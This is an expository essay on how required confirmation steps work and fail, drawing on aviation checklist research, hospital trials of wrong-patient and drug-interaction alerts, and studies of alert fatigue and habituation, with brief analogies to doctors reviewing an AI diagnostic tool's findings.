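Nobody asked the crew of Flight 255 about the flaps. A confirmation that depends on people to start it can fail because nobody starts it, as well as because someone answers carelessly. *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals* (Turner and Huntley, 1991), a study prompted by the accident, recommended research into interlocks that would prevent takeoff until the crew had completed the critical items.

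They also found 21 accidents and incidents between January 1983 and October 1986 in which crews had misused a checklist or had a defective one. In five, the crew had not used a checklist. Later figures suggest that the problem persisted. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist meant for it.

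### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Accidents are a poor guide to ordinary practice because investigators study only the flights that crashed. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 normal flights at three airlines and tried to record every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however small.

He recorded 899 deviations, between one and 38 per flight, with an average of 15. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot), and 314 other operating procedures. The checklist deviations were as follows.

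| Deviation in using a checklist | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting controls while reading the list, without the full sweep from memory beforehand | 48 |
| Answering without effectively checking the item by eye | 43 |
| Omitting an item, or answering it wrongly or incompletely | 42 |
| Starting the list late or at a bad moment | 31 |
| Reciting the list from memory | 17 |
| Not calling for the list | 13 |

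The 43 answers without an effective look include several kinds of lapse. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe a captain who answered "Closed" to the challenge "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. On another flight, a captain looking straight at the switch said that an air supply from the auxiliary engine was on when it was off. Berman and Dismukes suggest that he saw what he expected, which they call "looking without seeing".

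Only 18% of the deviations were corrected. The share was 35% for operating procedures, 14% for checklists (28 of 194) and 6% for monitoring. Much depended on whether anyone could notice the consequences. When a pilot failed to call for a checklist, a colleague who was expecting it usually spoke up, and crews corrected 10 of the 13 omissions. But a careless check looks much the same as a careful one if the controls happen to be right, and crews corrected only one of the 48 cases in which a pilot skipped the earlier sweep.

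Rank mattered as well. First officers corrected 12% of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains corrected 28% of those that first officers made. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often.

Dismukes and Berman put the rate of fifteen deviations per flight at well under 1% of opportunities, since one airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses and a pilot could deviate on each in several ways. On the 31 flights where the two researchers traced the consequences, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Some checks plainly worked. One captain forgot to tune a navigation radio, and the crew discovered this when they reached the item on the approach checklist.

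Answering a checklist item without looking at the control does harm only when the control is also set wrongly. Haste and distraction make both more likely, so checks tend to be weakest on the flights that most need them. On one of the 60 flights, a first officer forgot to set the pressurisation system, and the crew then missed the error on two successive checklists that covered that panel. In 2005, a Helios Airways crew in Cyprus made a similar mistake and also missed it on two checklists. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

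The count of 43 is approximate. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he could have missed a pilot whose eyes were elsewhere or wrongly counted one who glanced sideways. He was the only observer on each flight, so his records can't be checked against a second observer's. The crews also knew he was watching and may have been more careful than usual.

### Checklists that sense whether an item is done

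An electronic checklist can use the aircraft's sensors to confirm some items automatically. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the system Boeing developed for its 777. A box on the screen marks the current item and jumps back to any that the crew has skipped. Where a sensor can read a control, the item turns green only when the control is in the right position. The message "checklist complete" appears only after the last item is done. Sensors can't detect whether the pilots have held a proper briefing, so the pilots still have to confirm such items themselves.

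Boorman lists 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists and argues that the 777's on-screen checklist prevents or reduces all but one. In his example, Northwest 255, the first officer read out the final checklist before takeoff without realising that the crew had skipped the previous one. The final checklist had no flap item. The 777's screen always shows the next unfinished list, so he would have seen the taxi checklist with its flap item incomplete.

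To estimate the benefit more widely, Boorman and a colleague searched accident records from late 1978 to 2001 and selected 81 cases for close analysis. For each accident, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results. An accident with a 50% chance of a checklist error and an 80% chance of prevention would count as 0.4 of an accident prevented.

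| Type of electronic checklist | What it does | Estimated accidents prevented, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Keeps the crew's place and shows the next list | 8.3 |
| Connected to the aircraft, as on the 777 | Also senses many controls and selects the right list for a fault | 15.2 |
| Connected, with an alert | Also warns of an unfinished takeoff or landing list | 19.5 |

These figures are judgements about what might have happened, made by two Boeing employees, one who trained pilots to use the product and one who was an expert in its design. Boorman acknowledges that they "were not unbiased". They chose the 81 accidents because a checklist error seemed possible, so the results do not give the share of all accidents that such a system would prevent. The gain from 8.3 to 15.2 cannot be credited to sensing alone, because the connected version also finds the right emergency checklist.

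Two experiments summarised by Degani and Wiener offer some support. In 1980, Rouse and Rouse found that a computer display that dimmed each finished item led to fewer errors and faster work than paper. In a 1982 flight simulator experiment by Rouse, Rouse and Hammer, crews using a computer that sensed their actions made fewer errors than crews using paper, but took longer.

In Boorman's table, the only error left unprevented is forgetting every checklist for a phase of flight. This error has occurred in service. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, a column by a NASA psychologist, reports that some 777s rolled onto the runway with their flaps retracted. In some cases the screen still showed the checklist for the period after engine start because an interruption had kept the crew from calling up the next one. On the later 787, Boeing linked the checklist to satellite positioning so that the takeoff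 list appears automatically as the aircraft nears the runway.

### What happened to the crews' own checking

A checklist that checks the controls may lead pilots to check them less. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulator experiment in which 12 crews from one airline flew a routine four-leg trip. The experiment compared a paper checklist with two electronic designs. In the "manual-sensed" version, the computer sensed the controls but the crew still had to acknowledge each item. In the "automatic-sensed" version, the computer marked items as complete without waiting for the crew. The researchers reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to a system built to duplicate the crew's monitoring completely. The experiment could show this problem, but 12 crews were too few to measure its size precisely.

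*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared the same kinds of system in a simulated engine shutdown, and also compared crews working from memory with crews working from the list. The results suggest that crews gathered less information when the procedure became more automatic, whether they recalled the steps from memory or used a checklist that encouraged them to trust its display instead of the aircraft's own instruments. The researchers warned that this could lead to dangerous errors.

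The finding complicates Boorman's estimates, which are based on the assumption that pilots with a better checklist would otherwise behave as they did with paper. If pilots look at the instruments less, the system prevents some errors but makes others harder to catch, particularly when a sensor is wrong or the problem isn't on the list.

Dismukes and Berman saw something similar on ordinary flights. Airlines required one pilot to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and an automatic chime sounded at the same point. Pilots omitted the call or made it only after the chime 137 times, and the researchers estimate that crews missed the call about a third of the time. Automation complacency is one plausible reason, because the chime is very reliable, but pilots also have to make the call within a few busy seconds. If they wait for the chime, the call is no longer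 an independent check. The chime may not sound if the crew has set the automation wrongly, and pilots who are waiting for it then have nothing to prompt the call.

### What a spoken answer proves

Almost exactly a year after the Detroit accident, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 was waiting to leave Dallas-Fort Worth. *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* recounts how a controller unexpectedly told the crew to move past the aircraft ahead and cleared them for takeoff 30 seconds later. They hurried through the remaining checks. When the flight engineer read out the flap item, the first officer quickly replied "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", meaning that both flap readings were correct and the slats were extended. But the flaps and slats were retracted, the takeoff warning failed, and the Boeing 727 crashed just after leaving the ground.

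Unlike the Northwest crew, this crew went through the spoken flap check, in which one pilot asked about the flaps and another gave the required answer. NTSB investigators later timed the exchange on the voice recording. According to Degani and Wiener, less than a second passed between the challenge and the reply, which left little time to check anything.

A fast reply is therefore useful evidence that someone did not look, but people can also reply slowly without looking. The same is true of the time a doctor takes to confirm an AI's finding.

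As a remedy, Degani and Wiener want pilots to state the actual reading instead of "set" or "checked", and Turner and Huntley make a similar recommendation. This should work best when the correct reading changes from flight to flight. An altimeter has to match the day's air pressure, so a pilot cannot easily give the number without reading it. Flap settings vary less, and the Delta first officer's reply was specific but false.

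Pilots can answer a checklist truthfully and still confirm the wrong setting. In an incident report that Degani and Wiener quote, two pilots agreed that the heat and their aircraft's weight called for a flap setting of 5 instead of their usual 1. Both then prepared for a setting of 1 and acknowledged "flaps 1" on the checklist. The pilot who wrote the report noticed the mistake halfway down the runway.

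Berman and Dismukes also recommend pointing at each control while giving the answer, which they saw a pilot do. This slows the pilot down and draws both people's attention to the same place. They did not test whether it reduces errors, and a pilot can look at a control and still misread it, as the captain did with the air-supply switch. Barshi reports that NASA's eye-tracking studies have also found pilots who look at an instrument without taking in what it shows.

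When an AI tool suggests lung cancer, clicking a button marked "I have reviewed this finding" is like a pilot answering "set" to a checklist item. Asking the doctor to enter the shadow's position and width would be more like asking the pilot for the altimeter reading, as long as the software had not already displayed those values. Entering them would be better evidence that the doctor had looked at the image, but a doctor can measure an old scar accurately and still accept the tool's suggestion that it is cancer.

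## Identity checks and hard stops in electronic ordering

Hospitals can test a required step more rigorously than airlines have tested checklists, because they can randomly assign thousands of clinicians to different versions of their ordering software and count errors from its logs. Researchers in New York and Philadelphia have run such trials on orders placed for the wrong patient and on dangerous drug combinations.

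Jason Adelman, a hospital doctor in New York, became interested in wrong-patient orders after a case involving an elderly woman in hospital with an irregular heartbeat and bronchitis (Adelman, 2023). A resident clicked on the wrong name in the electronic record and ordered her a dose of methadone, a strong opioid, meant for a 35-year-old man. A pharmacist approved the order and a trainee nurse gave her the drug. Staff found her unresponsive several hours later, intubated her and moved her to intensive care.

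### Counting wrong-patient orders

Adelman wanted to test alerts that might prevent wrong-patient orders, but hospitals had no reliable way to count these errors because staff report few of their own mistakes. The *Measure Worksheet* of the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, cites an analysis of voluntary reports from 120 institutions. The average institution reported nine wrong-patient orders over seven months.

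Adelman's team developed a measure called retract-and-reorder. It searches the ordering log for orders that a clinician places for one patient, cancels within 10 minutes, and places again for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The clinician most likely noticed that the first order was in the wrong record.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked 223 of these events by phoning the clinicians soon afterwards, and confirmed that 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. The rest were false alarms. For example, a clinician might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to order the same thing for another patient.

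The researchers then applied the measure to a year of orders at four hospitals and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians made the error, and one in 37 inpatients received an order meant for someone else.

The phone calls also changed the accepted explanation of these errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the confirmed errors. Typically, a clinician opened another patient's record to deal with an interruption and then forgot to switch back. Clicking on the name next to the right one in a list, which researchers had thought was the main cause, accounted for only 10.6%.

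Retract-and-reorder detects only the errors that clinicians notice and correct. If clinicians place *E* wrong-patient orders and correct a share *c* of them in time, the measure counts *E* × *c*, plus false alarms. The number of real errors in the count would halve if an alert halved *E*, but also if the alert left *E* unchanged and made clinicians half as likely to notice an error afterwards, perhaps because they trusted the alert to have caught it. *c* can't be calculated from the log. One reviewer for the National Quality Forum objected that the link between these corrected errors and the ones that reach patients was unclear.

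Spector and colleagues, who include Adelman, reply that near misses and errors that reach patients have the same causes. They add that near misses are up to 100 times more common, which gives researchers enough events for a trial. The claim of shared causes is reasonable for errors that begin with an interruption, since the same lapse may be caught or may reach the patient. It is still an assumption, and all the results below for wrong-patient orders depend on it.

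### One click against re-entering details

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues compared two identity checks in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to continue. A third group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

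The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions. The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Re-entry reduced the odds by about 40% (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71), though Columbia University gives the figure as 41%. The click's interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference from ordering as usual, so its true effect may have been very small. The two intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that re-entry worked better.

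The true reductions may have been larger, because the count includes false alarms that an identity check would not prevent. Suppose that 24% of the events in the control group were false alarms, as in the earlier validation, and that neither check affected them. Of every 100 events, 76 would then be real errors. Re-entry would have cut these to about 36, a fall of 53%, and the click to about 60, a fall of 21%.

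When clinicians must type the intended patient's initials from memory, the software can compare them with the open record and block the order if they differ. Re-entry therefore combines a required confirmation with an interlock. A click doesn't indicate which patient the clinician has in mind, so it helps only if the clinician reads the name.

An identity check fails if the clinician copies the answer from the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx, where clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. The entry box covered about three-quarters of the screen but left the open record's header visible. A clinician who copied the header would pass even in the wrong record. Operators of the Therac-25 defeated a similar check by using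 the return key to copy the treatment settings.

At St. Barnabas, the software allowed one correction in case of a typing error. After a second wrong entry, it blocked the clinician from ordering. During testing, this lockout sometimes lasted for the patient's whole visit, so the clinician could no longer order anything for that patient. The hospital fixed the fault before the full launch.

Wrong-patient events in the emergency department fell by 35%, from an average of 6.125 a week to 4, in the eight weeks after the launch. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 32 events after the launch and there was no randomised control group. The department's share of the hospital system's events also fell, from 37% to 19%. These figures imply that events elsewhere in the system rose from about 10 a week to 17, so the weekly counts may have been unstable.

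Doctors also told Lombardi and colleagues that the box had made them realise they were in the wrong record before they typed anything. If this was common, much of the benefit came from the interruption rather than the software's comparison. The trial by Adelman and colleagues cannot separate these two effects, because re-entry both took longer than a click and required an answer. Another trial could do so by having one group type the patient's initials and another type a fixed word of similar length.

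### A delay of 2.5 seconds

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a step that added time without asking for more information. At the start of each ordering session in five New York emergency departments, a box displayed the patient's full name, date of birth and record number. Clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity and could not close the box for 2.5 seconds.

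Wrong-patient orders fell immediately by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% below its original level, so the box kept most of its effect even though clinicians must have seen it thousands of times.

The study was not randomised. Green and colleagues compared the departments with their own earlier records and, for the immediate effect, with inpatients over the same period. The inpatient comparison makes it less likely that a hospital-wide change caused the initial fall. Other causes are harder to rule out over two years, when staff and working practices in the departments could have changed.

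The 30% reduction is nearly twice what Adelman and colleagues found for a click without a delay, so the enforced pause may have helped. But emergency departments have more interruptions than most wards, and the two studies had different designs. Neither study compared the same box with and without a delay.

Clinicians looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. At 4.2 seconds each, that is nearly 1,300 boxes. NEJM Journal Watch reports about 2.1 minutes per physician per shift, which sounds much more acceptable, though both figures describe the same delay.

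According to Lombardi and colleagues, clinicians in Green's study abandoned about one ordering session in 200 because they had the wrong patient. At that rate, they would abandon six or seven sessions in the 1,300 it took to prevent one retract-and-reorder event. Some of these clinicians would probably have noticed the error before placing an order. Others might have placed one and never noticed, and the retract-and-reorder measure would then have missed a benefit of the box.

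A hospital could not tell from viewing times which individual clinicians had read the name. Clinicians who reported that they had the wrong patient looked at the box for 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for the others. But the standard deviation for all viewings was 4.0 seconds, five times the difference between the groups.

### Limiting clinicians to one open record

If clinicians order for the wrong patient because they switched between records, an obvious remedy is to let them open only one record at a time. In 2016, the US government's SAFER Guide, a set of recommendations for using electronic records safely, advised hospitals to set this limit. The limit is an interlock that requires no response from the clinician.

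In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to a limit of one open record or four. Between October 2015 and April 2017, the clinicians placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.90 to 1.20).

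The researchers caution that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of sessions, so the limit often changed nothing. This caveat applies less to the emergency department, where they had several records open in about 65% of sessions. Even there, the error rates were almost the same, at 157.8 per 100,000 with the limit and 161.3 without it. The interval for that comparison, 0.83 to 1.20, rules out a benefit as large as that of re-entry but not a small one.

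One possible reason is that the limit does not make anyone check whose record is open. A clinician who takes a phone call about another patient has to close the first record and open the second. They can then forget to switch back as easily as they could without the limit.

The limit also interfered with ordinary work. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (2026) explains that the SAFER Guide has since dropped its recommendation because of the trial's result and clinicians' reports of risky workarounds, including logging in with a colleague's credentials. Using a colleague's login also damages the record of who ordered what, which a hospital would need to learn how individual clinicians use the software.

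Some measures that don't force clinicians to do anything may work better. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that a photograph was associated with 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event.

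That matches the figure for re-entry, and photographs take none of the clinician's time. However, neither study randomly assigned patients to have a photograph, so patients with photographs may differ from those without, for example if staff are less likely to photograph someone who arrives in an emergency. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the patient, the clinician and the order, but this can't remove every difference.

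### Two alerts for dangerous drug pairs

In August 2006, researchers led by Brian Strom began two randomised trials, a week apart, at University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Both concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding when patients take it with certain other medicines. Each trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, mainly residents.

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), the other medicine was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), one of a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The control group received the ordering system's standard alert, which needed no response. The intervention group received an alert that asked for a "reason for override", according to Veeva's trial listing, so this alert was a soft stop.

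In the other trial, the medicine was the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Penn Medicine quotes Strom calling this combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions" known to matter. Clinicians in the intervention group saw a message saying the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop", meaning that it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

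In both trials, a "desired response" meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert.

| | Warfarin with an NSAID | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
|---|---|---|
| To continue, the clinician had to | Give a reason | Record one particular reason or phone the pharmacist |
| Control group | Standard alert with no response needed | Usual practice, with calls from pharmacists |
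| Desired responses, new alert | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
| Desired responses, control | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |

Asking for a reason did not produce the improvement Strom and colleagues had expected. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times those in the control group, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.16, which includes both a moderate benefit and a considerable harm.

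The near hard stop raised desired responses more than fourfold. A likely explanation is that clinicians could no longer continue with whatever reason came to mind. The greater danger of the drug pair doesn't explain the increase, because clinicians in that trial's control group gave fewer desired responses than those in the NSAID trial. Clinicians who received the near hard stop still reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts, and 78 of those reorders were for warfarin.

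The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the intervention group had not received warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that giving the control group only the usual calls from pharmacists would be unethical.

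Four of the 194 alerts (about 2%) led to delays. The alert produced roughly 85 more desired responses than expected at the control group's rate, or about 21 for each delay. The trial was too small to measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so we can't tell whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

The trial would also have counted it as a "desired response" if a clinician gave up on an order that a patient needed. Strom says that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, and that this is sometimes right, for instance in patients with HIV. The researchers found the delays only because the board had required them to monitor patients for harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) records that the hospitals abandoned the warning.

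A trial of AI advice would have the same difficulty if it counted only how often clinicians rejected the tool's suggestions. A step that made them reject more suggestions would reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, and the number of rejections would not distinguish the two effects.

### Other evidence on hard stops

Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of hard stops in electronic records. According to HealthITAnalytics, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how clinicians delivered care found improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. The benefits included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. One study found that urgent care clinics detected more ankle fractures, an outcome closer to diagnosis than what most of this research measured.

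Four studies directly compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three of them. Few studies reported what clinicians thought of the alerts. TechTarget quotes the reviewers as saying that two interventions were well accepted, in one case probably because the hard stops were infrequent. Powers and colleagues recommended that hospitals assess possible harms and involve clinicians in the design. Hospitals may be more likely to publish results for a hard stop that worked than for one they removed, which would make hard stops look more effective than they are.

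Recent work has added less than one might expect, given how old these trials are. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, found that all the studies of passive alerts reported positive results but that none was randomised. Only interruptive alerts had support from randomised trials. The review also warns of alert fatigue, citing research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

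A newer randomised pilot, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), tested alerts for errors in prescribing apixaban and rivaroxaban, two other drugs that prevent blood clots. It ran from August 2022 to April 2023. Only one prescriber asked to leave the trial, and 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the patient's data were incomplete. The researchers also had to correct faults in two kinds of alert and had trouble capturing data about them. The pilot is better evidence on whether a hospital can run such a trial than on whether the alerts prevent harm.

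### Effort, information and frequency

Steps that take more effort do not reliably work better. Re-entry took more effort than a click and prevented more errors. Giving a reason for an NSAID order also took more effort than ignoring the standard alert, but it brought no improvement. Having to close one record before opening another is also inconvenient, and it did not reduce wrong-patient orders.

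The information the clinician has to enter seems to matter more. The software can check initials typed from memory against the open record. The near hard stop accepted only one written reason, which applied to a particular group of patients, and sent all other orders to a pharmacist who could question them. A requirement to give any reason is much easier to meet, because a clinician who has already decided to prescribe two drugs will usually have some reason.

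The effect of a check also depends on the kind of error. Most wrong-patient orders are what Norman calls slips, actions the person didn't intend, which would explain why even a single click to confirm the patient had some effect. Clinicians who order warfarin with a painkiller generally intend to do so, and asking them for a reason did not change their minds.

How often a step appears affects its cost even if clinicians never tire of it. Lombardi and colleagues cite a figure of 6.6 seconds for each use of Adelman's re-entry step. If *t* is the time in seconds, *r* the error rate per session and *p* the share of errors prevented, then the time spent to prevent one error is:

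*t* ÷ (*r* × *p*)

In the trial of open records, the error rate was about 185 per 100,000 sessions on inpatient wards and about 8 per 100,000 in outpatient clinics. If re-entry prevents 40% of errors in each setting, preventing one error would take about 2.5 hours of clinicians' time on the wards and about 57 hours in the clinics. Clinicians would have corrected these errors themselves within 10 minutes, so preventing one that reaches a patient could take far more time. A hospital could reasonably require re-entry on its wards but not in its clinics.

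A rare alert can still be ineffective, though. The NSAID alert appeared only 464 times in 16 months, or about once for every two clinicians in the intervention group, and had no detectable effect. Those clinicians presumably saw many other alerts from the same system, so they may have learned to dismiss alerts before they saw this one.

A box asking "Why do you agree?" in an AI diagnostic tool could fail for the same reason as the NSAID alert, since a doctor who finds a false suggestion convincing can repeat the tool's explanation. A near hard stop, such as a required call to a radiologist, would probably change more decisions, but it would also delay treatment when the tool's suggestion was correct.

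A hospital also could not rely on a version of retract-and-reorder to find these errors. Searching its logs for AI suggestions that doctors accepted and then withdrew within minutes would miss the false suggestions that doctors still believed, because they would have no reason to withdraw them.

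## How alert fatigue weakens a required step

A required step protects patients only while clinicians pay attention to it. Alert fatigue has two competing explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians have too many alerts to sort through in the time available and miss the important ones. The other is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure dulls their response even when they have plenty of time. A hospital needs to know which it faces, because cutting useless alerts should relieve overload, but desensitisation might also require retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

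### Overload or desensitisation?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to vaccinate a patient, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

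The results for reminders were consistent with clinicians being overloaded. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeated for the same patient in the same year. Seeing more patients made no difference, so the amount of work alone did not seem to matter.

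The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether clinicians became desensitised to them, in which case acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only one reminder followed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

The test covered only six new reminders. The clinicians also received more than 4,000 reminders in a typical year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. The finding about repeats fits either explanation, because a repeat is both another useless item to sort and another exposure to the same message. It may not reflect fatigue at all, because the reason for overriding a reminder can persist. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, and a patient who refuses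 a vaccine once will often refuse it again.

Other evidence favours desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed a single alert over 55,649 visits to 418 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and physicians could carry on working without responding to it.

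At first, physicians responded to the alert in 50–60% of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then declined over many months. After adjustment for differences between physicians and patients, physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts of any kind in the previous 90 days responded in 39% of visits, compared with 20% for those who had seen more than 720. Competing alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded in 35% of visits with no competing alerts and 30% of visits with three or more.

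The slow decline suggests that physicians were becoming desensitised to alerts in general. If overload during the visit had been the main cause, the response rate should have dropped as soon as the extra alerts arrived. Desensitisation to alerts in general would also explain why Ancker and colleagues found no effect of how long one particular reminder had been in use. But Murad and colleagues did not assign alerts at random, and physicians who see many alerts may differ in other ways. They also counted only clicks in the alert as responses, so a physician who treated the depression without clicking was counted as ignoring the alert.

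### Habituation to computer warnings

Researchers in computer security study habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated. They can control how often people see a warning, which is difficult in a hospital.

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had 102 students install apps on their own phones over three weeks. Before each download, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. They had instructions to refuse any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. At first they refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%.

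The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, too few to overload anyone. They might instead have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another group had the same experience with warnings that kept changing in appearance and still refused 76% of the dangerous apps at the end. The response to warnings also partly recovered after a day or more without them.

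People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 paid online participants sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, they had to click through a box showing their score. Each person also saw one unexpected message, either after the first picture or after dismissing 14 score boxes. For some, this message was a request for their location that looked much like a score box. The published odds imply that about 25% of people allowed the request when it came after the first picture and about 46% when it came after the 14 boxes.

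Responses to two warnings that looked quite different from the score box did not change significantly, but few people accepted those warnings at either point, so the comparison is weak. The researchers also showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck, and they responded to it about as quickly early in the task as later. General tiredness should have changed that response too.

If the warfarin and NSAID alert in Philadelphia looked like the system's other alerts, this kind of habituation may be why it had no detectable effect.

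Some alert designs withstand repetition better than others. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people dismiss the same box repeatedly and then changed its text. With an ordinary box, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some designs meant to draw attention to the text also lost part of their effect, but the two that forced people to interact with the text did not. Re-entering a patient's initials requires a similar interaction. A plain delay can also remain effective, as the 2.5-second identity box in New York kept most of its effect for two years.

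### Why most alerts are false alarms

Students in the app experiment had good reason to read their warnings, because more than a third of them listed a dangerous permission. Hospital alerts are often much less informative. The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of its warnings that are correct. It depends on the alert's sensitivity (the share of dangerous orders that trigger it), its specificity (the share of safe orders that do not) and how common dangerous orders are:

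*positive predictive value = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms)*

Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders, 10 of which are dangerous. An alert with 90% sensitivity catches nine of them. With 90% specificity, it also goes off for 10% of the 990 safe orders, which is 99 false alarms. Clinicians therefore see 108 alerts, of which nine, or about 8%, are correct.

| Dangerous orders | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 1,000 orders | Correct alerts | Positive predictive value |
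|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 109 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 19 | 9 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 101 | 0.9 | 0.9% |

Raising the sensitivity barely changes the result, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of safe orders. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the false alarms. The same alert is also far more useful where dangerous orders are common.

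A clinician who dismissed all 108 alerts in the first row without reading them would be right 99 times (92%) but would miss all nine dangerous orders. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may do something similar called probability matching, which means acting on a signal about as often as it has proved correct. A clinician who accepted a random 8% of these alerts would, on average, stop fewer than one of the nine dangerous orders.

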